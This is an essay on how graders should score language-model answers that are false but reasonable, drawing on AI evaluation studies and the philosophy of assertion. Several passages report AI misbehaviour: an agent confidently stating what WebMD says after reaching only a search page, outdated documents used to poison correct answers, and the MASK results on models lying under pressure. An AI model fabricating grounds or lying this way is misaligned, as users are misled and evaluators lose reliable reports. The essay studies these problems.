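# How to grade model answers that are reasonable but false

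## How a false answer can be reasonable, and what a grader must decide

People who build, buy or study language models grade the models' answers to learn how far they can rely on them. The grader, a person or another program, checks each answer against the facts as the grader has them and records a result. Usually the grader checks only whether the answer is true. That works only when the true answers are also the ones the model had good grounds for. A model can guess correctly, or it can report a reliable source accurately and still be wrong because the source was out of date.

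Philosophers have an older version of this dispute about human speakers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Timothy Williamson gave a fuller defence of the idea that people should assert only what they know. Critics reply that this standard condemns people who say something false that they had good reason to believe. Turri, in *Objections and Replies*, calls these cases "unlucky falsehoods". Anyone who writes a grading rule for a language model has to decide how to treat the same cases.

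### Six answers about a museum

A user asks a model with web access when a museum closes today. The museum's website gives the usual closing time, 18:00, but today the museum is closing at 16:00. The only public sign of the change is a notice the staff posted this morning.

Under a truth-only rule, an answer passes if it is true. Under the knowledge-based rule, it passes only if it is true and the model had adequate grounds for it. An excuse convention, added to a rule, passes a reasonable false answer or penalizes it less than a careless one. The last column of the table shows the knowledge-based rule with such a convention added.

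| Answer | Truth-only rule | Knowledge-based rule | Knowledge-based rule plus excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "16:00", after finding the notice | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B: "18:00", from the website | Fail | Fail | Pass, or fail at a lower penalty |
| C: "16:00", a guess | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| D: "20:00", a guess | Fail | Fail | Fail at the full penalty |
| E: "The website says 18:00" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
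| F: "I don't know" | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The passes for E depend on reading it literally, since the website does say 18:00. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper on language models, compares quoting to reading aloud, where the speaker does not present the content as her own claim. But the user asked when the museum closes, and may well turn up at 17:00 after reading E. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards, suggests weighting each reading of an ambiguous statement by how likely a listener is to take it that way. If most users would take E to mean that the museum closes at 18:00, a grader should treat it much like B.

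F is an abstention, so it makes no claim about the museum and cannot be false about it. But "I don't know" is still a claim about the model, and it would be false if the model had just read the notice. How many points F deserves is a separate question.

### Right answers without grounds

In the table, the truth-only and knowledge-based rules disagree only on C. A and C have identical text, so a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell them apart and in practice applies the truth-only rule, whatever the written instructions are. To fail C, the grader needs a record of what the model looked at.

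*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one recent evaluation, tested agents that operate a web browser by reading the screen and clicking. For each of 220 tasks, human annotators listed the evidence that a reliable answer would need. On the 70 English tasks, the agent built on Google's Gemini gave a successful-looking answer 87.14% of the time. The figure fell to 70.00% when the required evidence also had to have appeared on the agent's screen, and to 55.71% when the answer's main claims also had to stay within that evidence. In one example, an agent confidently reported what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, though it had reached only a search page with loosely related results.

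That gap of 31 points is not a count of lucky true answers, because the study counts an answer as a success if it appears to complete the task, which is a looser standard than truth. Nam and colleagues also concede that their criterion may give too little credit to answers that combine observed evidence with common sense. Their tasks depend on prices, availability and other details that change, so a model's memory is poor grounds for an answer, though it would be fine for a stable fact such as the boiling point of water.

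*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) isolated luck more cleanly, though with small artificial puzzles. A model was given a table with one relevant field missing and could make one call to look it up. Each puzzle had two versions that looked identical to the model, and the natural guess was right in one and wrong in the other. Qwen3-32B gave an unsupported answer in 21 of 64 cases, of which 11 happened to be right and 10 wrong. A truth-only grader would pass 54 of the 64 answers, and a knowledge-based grader would pass 43. The near-even split comes from the design, so it doesn't measure how often guesses succeed in real use. In a separate experiment, a Gemma 4 model made the call in all 512 first responses and never guessed. Still, the 21 answers show why somebody might want to fail C, since the model did the same thing in each of them and only the hidden field determined which were true.

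The choice of rule can also change which model looks best. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) counts an AI agent's correct answer as evidence-grounded only if the agent reacts when the experimenters withdraw the evidence and changes its answer when they reverse it. By this standard, the Claude agents' score drops from 95% to 41%. Two agents that answered every item correctly had the lowest evidence-grounded scores of the six tested, but six agents are too few to establish that the ranking inverts. Some of the correct answers that failed this test fit a pattern of recall, and a grader might reasonably count sound recall as adequate grounds, so 41% probably underestimates the share of answers that the knowledge-based rule would pass.

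### Well-grounded answers that are false

An outdated source is enough to produce Answer B, without malice or faulty reasoning. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with a genuine official source for the old position. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided, then supplied the outdated document. Without any instruction to trust it, the document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones. In a stress test on GPT-5.5, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

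Whether those answers were reasonable is debatable. The documents, such as the museum's website, were authentic, but the models had just shown that they could produce the current answer without help, so their total evidence was arguably mixed. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a clearer case. The experimenters replaced a correct value throughout the passages they gave to a model, and the model wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, even though it matches the passages. Agreement with a source makes an answer reasonable only if the source deserved trust. Evans and colleagues similarly hold that a false statement based on an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe the source.

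The same answer as in B would be careless if the search had returned both the website and the notice and the model had still said "18:00", because the evidence it had would no longer support that answer. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic that can distinguish these cases. For each wrong answer, it checks whether the search returned the pages containing the right one. It then reruns the model on those pages alone and, if the model succeeds, on the same pages mixed with the misleading ones. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main bottleneck came after the search. The models often had everything they needed, but conflicting pages misled them, so missing evidence would not excuse those errors. The questions were deliberately hard and about fast-changing facts, so the proportions may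 well differ elsewhere.

### Excusing the verdict or the penalty

An excuse for B can change either the verdict, which is whether the answer broke the rule, or only the penalty, which is the score or reward that follows. These are easy to confuse. If the excuse changes the verdict, the grader records no breach, and if it changes only the penalty, the grader still records the breach but reduces the penalty for it.

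With a full verdict excuse added to the knowledge-based rule, answers A and B of the first four pass, while C and D fail. A rule that required only adequate grounds would give the same verdicts, so truth no longer affects them. With a penalty excuse, B remains a breach, and the rule is still factive, meaning that any false statement breaks it whatever the speaker's evidence.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 like A, 15 like B and 5 like D. Under the verdict excuse its pass rate is 95%, and a reader can't tell from that figure that 15 users arrived at a locked door. Under a penalty excuse the pass rate is 80%, which still counts those 15 answers as false. If the model loses one point for each careless error and a fifth of a point for each excused one, it loses 8 points in total, rather than the 20 it would lose if no errors were excused.

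*Truthful AI* has elements of both. Its central standard is that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where the system could feasibly have recognized this. On the ordinary reading, B does not breach this standard, which makes this a verdict excuse. Evans and colleagues also want sanctions to rise sharply with the severity of a violation, so that a claim far from the truth is penalized much more than a near miss. This adjusts the penalty according to how wrong the answer was, so it would not by itself help a model that had good evidence for a badly wrong answer.

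### Reasonable on whose evidence

Whether an answer is reasonable depends on which evidence counts, and the obvious choice is the evidence the model had. The grader in *EVIDENT*, for example, uses screenshots from the agent's original run and does not revisit the live website, which may have changed since. A *reasonable false answer* is therefore one that is false even though the evidence available to the model supported it.

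If "available" information covers only what the model actually read, a model that stops at the first page has an excuse for missing everything on the second. Evans and colleagues therefore count all information that the system could easily access, and they would hold a developer or owner responsible for information they should have given the system. When the right page is missing from the search results, Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to retrieval if the model's queries were adequate, and to the query if the model searched for the wrong thing. A model that never searched for today's notices has a weaker excuse than one that searched properly and found nothing.

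The grader's evidence can differ from the model's. To decide whether an answer is *true*, the grader should use everything known, including facts that came out later. Using those later facts to decide whether it was *reasonable* is hindsight. B looks foolish because the grader knows about the notice. Sometimes the grader knows less than the model. Graders often work from a reference answer, the answer stored as correct, which can go out of date. When Hu and colleagues examined annotation errors in their data, they found that 86% came from changes in the world. In 76% of the errors the answer had changed, and in another 10% the source pages no longer supported it. A grader whose stored answer is still "18:00" will fail A and pass B.

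A grader could instead ask what a careful expert would have found. An expert might have phoned the museum, in which case B is careless. *Truthful AI* uses a milder standard, which is what other AI systems built for similar purposes would say in the same situation. Evans and colleagues avoid judging a system by its own ability because that would reward companies for deploying weak systems. They acknowledge that comparing a system with its peers has a weakness, since systems with similar incentives may all make the same false claim.

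### Truthfulness and honesty

None of this shows whether a model is honest. *Truthful AI* calls a system truthful if it says only what is true, and honest if it says only what it believes. B is usually honest but false. A model that found the notice and said "18:00" to sell more afternoon tickets would be dishonest as well as wrong. An honest model can still be careless, for example if it reports a belief it formed by misreading the page.

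Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty and accuracy separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They gave a model a prompt that created a reason to lie about a fact, then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as the model's belief. They scored honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with that belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Across 27 models of that period, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty tended to fall (−0.60), a difference that a single "truthfulness" score would have obscured.

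Treating consistent answers as beliefs is a working definition that will not always be usable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that it assesses to be true. Where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, it calls honesty "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues also worry that if developers reward both honesty and a convenient falsehood, training may produce a system that believes the falsehood. For B, a grader can largely avoid the problem by using a log of searches and pages to check what the evidence supported, which requires no access to beliefs.

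### What grades are for, and who gives them

Grades feed into different decisions. Many become benchmark scores. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual recall, one model grader sorts answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, so F has its own label. Other grades serve as training rewards, which steer a model towards some answers and away from others. *VeriGraph* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse data, computes rewards with a model grader that receives the final answer and the evidence submitted for it. The grader's criteria list correctness and faithfulness to the evidence separately, and the knowledge-based rule needs both. Finally, grades could inform release decisions. Evans and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify systems before deployment and rule on alleged falsehoods afterwards.

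The form of the excuse matters differently in benchmarks and in training. A buyer comparing benchmark scores sees pass rates, which a verdict excuse changes directly. In training, the reward shapes the model, so a breach that carries no penalty has the same effect as no breach.

Graders may be people, simple programs or other language models, and one project can use all three. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what models know about English and Kiswahili for teaching young children to read. Human experts vetted the questions, and a program that matches text patterns scored the multiple-choice items. A panel of three models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini-3.6 Flash) graded the short answers by majority vote. All three agreed on 97.0% of the short answers in Kiswahili and 92.1% in English. The panel compares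 each answer with the accepted ones, but it could not tell A from C because the researchers remove the model's reasoning to keep a long trace from obscuring the answer.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, uses the median score of three open-weight graders. These graders do assess legal reasoning, because an exam essay states its reasons. Panels of either kind help when one grader is unusually harsh or makes an isolated mistake. They do not help when the graders share an error, since averaging cannot remove it, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. For example, if three graders all have 18:00 as the museum's closing time, all three will fail answer A.

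## Philosophical arguments for a knowledge rule and for excuses

Philosophers who disagree about answer B disagree about the rule of assertion, which governs when a speaker may state flatly that something is so. "The museum closes at 18:00" is an assertion, while a question or a line read from a script is not. The rule concerns only how well placed the speaker is to make the claim, not other faults such as being rude or beside the point.

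### Four candidate rules

*The truth about assertion and retraction*, a review of the experimental literature by Kneer and Marsili, sorts most proposed rules for assertion into four groups. Under the knowledge rule, a speaker may assert something only if she knows it. Williamson is its best-known defender, and Keith DeRose and John Hawthorne also defend it. William Alston and Matthew Weiner require that the statement be true. Igor Douven, Jennifer Lackey and Jonathan Kvanvig require rational or justified belief, though in Lackey's version the speaker need not believe the statement as long as it would be reasonable for her to believe it. Kent Bach requires only that the speaker believe what she says.

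| Rule | B: false, from the website | C: true, a guess | D: false, a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Truth | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Justified belief | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Belief | No breach | Breach unless the speaker believes it | Breach unless the speaker believes it |

A grader who wants to fail the lucky guess in C, whatever the guesser believes, therefore has to choose between the knowledge rule and the justified-belief rule, which differ only on answer B.

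Knowledge in this literature requires slightly more than truth plus adequate grounds. Turri describes Angelo, who hears two loud bangs in a forest during deer season and concludes that someone is hunting nearby. The bangs came from a backfiring vehicle, but a silent bowhunter happens to be stalking a deer a short way off. Angelo's belief is true and he has good evidence for it, yet most philosophers would deny that he knows, because his evidence has nothing to do with why the belief is true. They call such examples Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. A grader who applies the knowledge-based rule would normally pass such an answer, because the grader would not see the coincidence in the model's log.

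### Williamson's arguments

Williamson bases his arguments for a knowledge rule on how people talk. Greenberg clearly summarizes them in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* before rejecting their conclusion.

Suppose your ticket has lost an enormous lottery, but the organizers haven't announced the result. It seems wrong to tell someone flatly "My ticket didn't win", although this is true and almost certain on your evidence. A truth rule can't explain why, but the knowledge rule can if high probability alone is never enough for knowledge. The example also counts against any justified-belief rule on which high probability is enough. But Benton, in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion*, puts little weight on it, because some people, including defenders of the knowledge rule, don't find the statement clearly improper.

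Williamson has a better argument, based on the sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." The sentence sounds defective, though it could easily be true. To know it, you would have to know both halves. But if you know that it is raining, the second half is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. So nobody can know the sentence, and under the knowledge rule nobody may assert it. A truth rule would permit asserting it whenever it was true.

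Finally, "How do you know?" is a normal reply to an assertion, even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge. Benton adds that people can challenge an assertion more strongly by asking "Do you know that?", or more strongly still by saying "You don't know that!", which rejects the speaker's authority outright. People also accept "I don't know" as a reason for not answering a question, and they treat "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" as the same request.

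Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, is willing to grant that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, but he denies that this settles when they are allowed to assert it. People who walk into a shop represent themselves as interested in buying something, yet no rule forbids them to just browse. He also points to a rival explanation from Peter van Elswyk, on which plain statements in English contain an unpronounced "I know". "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" would then sound contradictory because of what it means, and no rule would be needed to explain it.

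The reply in *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) is probably the more damaging one. "John will bring Indian food, but there's the tiniest chance he won't" sounds just as bad as the sentence about rain. If such sentences reveal the rule of assertion, then the rule requires absolute certainty, and hardly anyone could ever meet it when saying where they parked the car. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest instead that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but they admit that they cannot explain why this requirement would exist.

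Greenberg accepts that some assertions are wrong in the way Williamson thinks but sees no need for a special rule of assertion. Greenberg's reason is that sincerely asserting something is acting on a belief, and people shouldn't act on epistemically faulty beliefs. The dispute is then about what makes a belief faulty. Anyone writing a grading rule can therefore ask which faults matter without first deciding whether assertion has a rule of its own.

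### Breaking a rule without blame

Douven, Lackey and Kvanvig think the knowledge rule gets cases like B wrong. As Turri reconstructs their argument, someone who makes a reasonable false statement does not deserve criticism, so they have probably not broken the rule of assertion. The rule therefore probably does not require truth. Since knowledge does require truth, the rule is probably not the knowledge rule.

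Defenders of the knowledge rule deny that a speaker who deserves no criticism must have followed the rule. Turri's counterexample is Brenda, who enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar. She buys a packet labelled "natural sugar", but the factory has filled it with an artificial sweetener that looks the same. Brenda breaks the contest rules, but nobody should blame her. On this view, the speaker in B also broke the rule and is blameless, and critics who feel that she did nothing wrong have mistaken her blamelessness for compliance. Turri calls this tendency excuse validation and has tested for it in experiments.

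The reply needs an account of what the blameless speaker got right. DeRose supplies one by distinguishing primary propriety, which is whether the speaker followed the rule, from secondary propriety, which is whether she reasonably believed that she was following it. Benton explains why any rule produces both kinds of assessment. If you may do something only under a certain condition, you should hold back whenever you think the condition isn't met. The speaker in B has only secondary propriety, because she reasonably but wrongly thinks that she knows the closing time. A quiz contestant who blurts out an answer she knows, while convinced that she has forgotten it, follows the knowledge rule but lacks secondary propriety.

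Other theorists can draw this distinction too. Weiner can say that a speaker who aims to say only what is true should have evidence for it, so C is reckless despite following the truth rule. With this addition, a truth theorist can say that B breaks the rule blamelessly and that C is blameworthy, which is close to the knowledge theorist's view. Kneer and Marsili report a related worry from Peter Pagin, that philosophers who appeal to excuses can dismiss awkward intuitions too easily, so the evidence can't decide between the rival rules.

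### What is left once justified falsehoods are excused

Even if the knowledge theorist excuses every justified falsehood, her rule can still differ from the justified-belief rule in two ways.

One difference is who gets excused. As Benton quotes it, Williamson's condition is that the speaker very probably *knows* the claim, given her evidence. This is stricter than requiring that the claim is very probably true. Suppose the holder of the lottery ticket said "My ticket didn't win," but it did. A justified-belief rule that looks only at probability would cover her, because her claim was overwhelmingly likely to be true, but Williamson's excuse does not, because she had no reason to think that she knew it.

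The same could happen at the museum. Imagine a model that cannot load the museum's page but has read that 95 of the city's 100 museums close at 18:00. "18:00" is a good bet. But the model has no information about this museum, and an excuse convention modelled on Williamson's condition would not cover the answer if it turned out false, whereas it would cover B. (A defender of the justified-belief rule could raise her own standard to match. The two sides would then blame exactly the same people.)

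The two views also differ on the verdict. Knowledge theorists excuse the speaker in B but still hold that the speaker broke the rule, which gives the speaker a reason to correct the record. Kneer and Marsili think the speaker broke no rule, and regard taking the statement back as appropriate but not required. The knowledge theorist's excuse therefore removes the penalty but leaves the verdict in place, and a rubric that lets the excuse change the verdict has in effect adopted a justified-belief rule.

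Graham calls this reply "the excuse maneuver" and thinks it fails. He takes our rule of assertion to be a social norm, which a community teaches and enforces through praise and blame. Professional basketball has an official rule on contact that referees seldom apply, but the social norm is the more lenient rule they do enforce. If people don't blame a speaker for reasonable false statements, the natural conclusion is that no social norm forbids them. Graham also cites experiments in which people could say that the speaker had broken the rule inadvertently, and most declined to.

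Kneer and Marsili also object that defenders of factive rules treat survey evidence inconsistently. The defenders counted early surveys in their favour because these seemed to show people rejecting reasonable false statements. When later surveys showed people accepting such statements, the defenders answered that people were merely excusing the speaker.

This is a serious problem for the claim that ordinary speakers follow a knowledge rule. We can tell that Brenda broke the rules of her contest, however we feel about her, because those rules are written down. The rule for assertion is not written down, and people's judgments about cases are a large part of the evidence for what it is. If theorists may set those judgments aside whenever they conflict with a proposed rule, little evidence remains to test it.

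A grading rubric, though, *is* a rule book. Its writers can make truth a condition for passing, and B then breaks the rule as plainly as Brenda did. Graham's objection doesn't apply to that decision. But the writers can't defend the requirement by claiming that everyone already follows such a rule. They would have to argue that it serves the people who use the grades.

### Truth as success, and the case for weak assertion

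Graham, like Kneer and Marsili, keeps an important place for truth. He suggests that the best assertions express knowledge, but that an assertion can be permissible with less. Turri defended much the same position in 2014 and gave it up after his work on excuse validation. Kneer and Marsili propose that truth determines whether an assertion succeeds. A speaker whose assertion is false can fail without breaking any rule, like a footballer who takes a penalty fairly and misses. They also compare the rule of assertion to traffic regulations, which exist to prevent accidents but do not forbid accidents as such. The regulations govern what drivers can control, and a rule requiring good evidence would likewise govern what speakers can control.

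A grader who followed this proposal would give each answer one mark for success and another for conduct. B would fail on success and pass on conduct, and C would do the reverse. A grader who used the knowledge rule with a penalty excuse would record nearly the same information, namely that B was false and that the speaker had good grounds. The results differ when somebody reduces the record to a single pass rate. If "pass" means permissible conduct, B passes under this proposal but not under the knowledge rule, which only excuses it.

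Mandelkern and Dorst think that even justified belief, as philosophers usually understand it, is too strict a requirement for assertion. In one of their examples, a lottery has 2,000 tickets, of which Claire holds 500 and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. When Jill is asked who will win, she says, "It'll be Claire." They think this sounds fine, though Claire's chance is only one in four. In another case, 98 people have accepted invitations to a gala. If each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up, the probability that all 98 come is about 37%, yet "Ninety-eight" is still a good answer to "How many guests will there be?" They explain these cases as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In their view, a speaker should say the strongest thing she believes about the question, and belief can rest on weak evidence.

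Critics reply that Jill is only predicting or guessing, and that the standard for real assertion is stricter. Mandelkern and Dorst say they know of no way to tell the two apart without assuming the stricter rule. But in most of their examples, everyone in the conversation already knows that certainty is unavailable, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for today's closing time usually assumes that it has looked it up. Mandelkern and Dorst allow the standard to rise with the context, as it does for a witness under oath, so a grader can accept their view and still fail confident guesses about opening hours.

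### Could the model have said something weaker?

There is an argument that B needs no excuse. The model that read the website was in a position to know that the website gave the closing time as 18:00. It could have given answer E, "The website says 18:00", which is true. So it could have followed the knowledge rule and still answered. Benton's examples show that English has many ways to do this, such as "reportedly", "I think" and "perhaps", each of which the speaker can combine with "but I don't know". Turri found support for the idea when he asked people what a speaker with misleading evidence should say. The most common answer was that she should say her claim was "probably" true.

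The argument has some force when the evidence contains a warning. If the page was last updated two years ago, or includes a line about checking for daily notices, answering only "18:00" starts to look careless, and the model could easily say "The website says 18:00, but check for notices."

Without a warning, the argument is much weaker. A speaker who reasonably thinks she knows something has no reason to hedge. Benton observes that "Amia reportedly went home early; indeed, I know she did" sounds odd, because claiming to know makes the hedge pointless. The model in B had a good source and no sign of trouble. Only someone who has seen the notice would know that a weaker statement would have been true, so a grader who faults the model for not choosing one is relying on hindsight.

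An attribution such as "The website says 18:00" is also an assertion, and it is false if the model misread a table, mistook the summer hours for the winter ones, or opened the page of a different museum with the same name. If the mistake was understandable, we again have to ask whether the model has an excuse, this time for the false attribution. The model could qualify its claim further by saying "I seem to have read that the website says 18:00", but it could keep adding such qualifications indefinitely.

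Hedging also makes answers less informative. Mandelkern and Dorst describe the extreme case, in which a speaker who cares only about accuracy will say that John is going to bring *something* for dinner. A model that attributed or qualified every sentence would rarely be wrong, but its users couldn't tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. E also doesn't help users who take it to mean the same as B. The availability of E therefore shows that the knowledge rule is less harsh than critics suggest, but we still have to decide about B.

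### Whether a chatbot can be excused

The arguments so far would apply to a human speaker. But an excuse is a response to blame, and it isn't obvious that anyone can blame a language model, or even that its answers are assertions.

There is a reasonable case that chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, note that developers tune chatbots to give informative output and that people worry about false statements in a factual answer but not in a short story. Much of the time, chatbots also defend their claims when challenged and retract them when corrected. The case against rests on doubts about whether they understand what they say, have beliefs and intentions, and can take part in a practice governed by rules.

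Butlin and Viebahn (2025) focus mainly on rules in *AI assertion*, and argue that only something we can sanction can assert. Williams and Bayne explain that, on this argument, sanction has three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots may meet the first two, since people do track how reliable they are and human ratings shape them during training. Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail the third, because nothing is bad for a system that has no interests. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Although it responds to criticism in a sense, pressing the button does not sanction it.

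Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Successful assertion, he argues, depends on a kind of respect, in which the speaker gives due weight to what the listener is trying to find out. In a joint activity, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. We don't owe it to present-day language models, so they can't have been showing it to us, and therefore they do not assert. Readers who are unsure what we owe such systems can question that premise. His examples are GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but neither his argument nor Butlin and Viebahn's depends mainly on how capable a model is, so better models would not by themselves refute either argument.

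Williams and Bayne take a middle position. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today has not quite made an assertion but is on the way to making one. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same broad category. People can assess a proto-asserter by the usual rules and correct it, even if they cannot fully sanction it.

Whichever side is right, a grader can keep the excuse reply's verdict that a false answer is wrong, since people can call a thermometer's reading wrong without supposing that the thermometer asserted anything. The grader can also keep a narrower version of DeRose's secondary question by asking whether the evidence in the log supported the answer, while leaving open whether the model reasonably *believed* that it was following a rule.

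We excuse Brenda because blaming her would be unfair, but this usual reason for leniency may not apply to a model. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, lowering a model's training reward is more like pressing the thermometer's button than punishing someone, so fairness to the model is no reason to reduce the penalty for B. A smaller penalty would need a different justification, such as its effect on how the model answers later.

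Blame may instead belong to a person or organization behind the model. Philip Nickel compares machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks in the shop, but he is responsible for the request. On this view, if the museum ran the chatbot and stood behind its answers, the museum itself told the visitor "18:00". It would have no excuse, however reasonable the answer was on the model's evidence, because its own staff had posted the notice that morning. The comparison is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because, as Williams and Bayne point out, there is usually no one it clearly speaks for.

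## Experiments on how people judge reasonable false statements

Philosophers on both sides of the argument about answer B have claimed that ordinary speakers agree with them. Since 2013 some of them have tested this, mostly by giving people short stories (vignettes) about a character who has good evidence for something false. Participants say whether the character should state it, or whether she broke a rule by stating it.

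### Maria's inventory

*The test of truth* (Turri, 2013) introduced the vignette that started the debate. Maria collects watches and keeps an up-to-date inventory, which she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory says that she does. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others read that it was wrong. Turri asked both groups whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When the inventory was wrong, 80% said no, compared with 3% when it was right. Maria's evidence is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from whether the claim is true.

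That experiment had only 66 participants, but the result held up when Turri varied the procedure with new groups. Some people first had to say whether Maria's belief was reasonable, and 68% of them still thought that she shouldn't make the claim. Raising the stakes made no clear difference either. The share who said she shouldn't make it was 71% when a neighbour asked out of curiosity, 65% when an insurance appraiser asked and 74% when a federal prosecutor did. People's reasons also seemed to match their answers. In one group, 92% of those who said no reported that the truth had mattered more to them than Maria's evidence, while 85% of those who said yes reported that her evidence had mattered more.

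Turri repeated the test in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, this time registering his sample size and exclusion rules in advance. Among the 210 participants left after exclusions, 18.8% of those who read the false version said that Maria should make the claim, compared with 92.7% of those who read the true version. This replication leaves little doubt about how Americans answer this question about this story.

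Their answers are harder to interpret. In one of the 2013 experiments, Turri let people choose Maria's reply from seven options, ranging from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". Although "probably" was the most common choice when the inventory was wrong, a surprising number chose a reply that contradicted the inventory. Maria has no reason to say that she doesn't own the watch, so these participants must have been relying on what the story had told them but not Maria. If some of the people who answered the yes/no question did the same, their "no" may mean only that the claim would be false.

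### June's clock, Bob's friend and Carlos's gate

In *The norm of assertion* (2018), Markus Kneer found the opposite majority with other stories. In one, June is at a station when a friend on the phone asks her the time. The platform clock shows 5:30, but it stopped weeks ago and the time is really 4:18. Of the participants who read this version, 65% said that June should say it is 5:30. When Kneer asked instead whether she was permitted to say so, or whether it was appropriate, the figure rose to 85%. At most 3% misread the story and thought it really was 5:30.

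In another version, the stopped clock happened to show the right time. Of the people Kneer asked about what June should say, only 38% thought she knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it. This is a Gettier case like Angelo's, so nearly all of them approved of a claim that a strict knowledge rule would forbid.

The largest test is in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021), which recruited 1,091 people for two studies, 495 of them for the one about false claims. In that study's story, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese thought Bob should say that she drives an American car. Truth still mattered somewhat, because people accepted the claim more often when Jill had kept her American car.

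Kneer's other study varied the speaker's evidence. A woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had read this on the departures list, at least 96% of participants in each country accepted his statement. When he couldn't find the flight and had only a hunch, 12% accepted it in the United States, 7% in Germany and 2% in Japan. Kneer concludes that people require a speaker to have good reasons for a statement but don't require the statement to be true.

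This supports failing a model that guesses, but it doesn't directly test answer C, the guess that turns out to be right. Participants never learned which gate the flight left from. They may have assumed that a hunch about a gate number was probably wrong, and some might have been kinder to Carlos if they had known that the woman caught her plane.

Like Kneer, Reuter and Brössel (2018) argue from experiments in *No Knowledge Required* that the rule is justified belief. Kneer describes experiments by Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann as similar in spirit to his own, with consistent results.

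### The dispute over "should"

One explanation for the conflicting majorities is that the word "should" is ambiguous. Reuter and Brössel point out that it can express an obligation or describe what would serve someone's goals. They illustrate the second use with a test psychologists give to young children. Somebody hides an object in one container and leaves the room, and another person moves it to a different one. If we ask whether the first person should look in the original container when she comes back, the natural answer is no, because the object isn't there. That answer doesn't mean she has broken any rule about what to believe. Similarly, Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, and saying that she owns the watch won't achieve that.

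Reuter and Brössel would rather ask what Maria is *permitted* to say. Kneer has a similar worry about the word "should". Being allowed to wear jeans to a wedding doesn't mean you should, and a rule of assertion may likewise only limit what people are allowed to say. His data show that the choice of word can affect how people judge false claims. In a 2018 version of the car story, 65% said Bob should make the false claim, and 90% said it would be appropriate. But the wording made no significant difference in his experiment with a seven-point scale or in the airport story.

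Turri replies that people were applying a standard specific to assertion. He cites the experiment with the neighbour, the appraiser and the prosecutor, in which higher stakes didn't make people stricter. According to *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, he found in other experiments that truth strongly affected people's answers even after he controlled for their judgments about practical matters.

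The stakes experiment counts against the idea that people were worrying about consequences, but it is only weak evidence against Reuter and Brössel's reading. Maria presumably wants to tell the truth whoever is asking, so on their reading people should reject the false claim at every level of stakes, and they did. The fact that some participants wanted Maria to contradict her own inventory also fits that reading better than Turri's.

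But people may take questions about what is "permitted" or "appropriate" to be about blame. Replying to Kneer in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion* (2018), Turri accepts that what a speaker should say may differ from what she is permitted to say, and suggests studying how permission relates to blamelessness. If "it was appropriate" partly means "don't blame him", then some of the people in Kneer's 85% and 90% may be excusing the speaker without thinking that he followed the rule.

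### The dispute over the stories

Reuter and Brössel also object to the statement in the watch story that Maria knows her inventory isn't perfect, which may suggest that she should have ruled out a mistake before answering. When they deleted it, most of their participants said that she should make the false claim. But when Turri tested his original text with and without the statement, deleting it made no difference. He lists other changes that could explain Reuter and Brössel's result. In their version, for instance, Maria actually makes the assertion, her evidence is described as "malfunctioning", and there is more emphasis on her being unaware of the problem. They also gave participants three possible answers instead of two.

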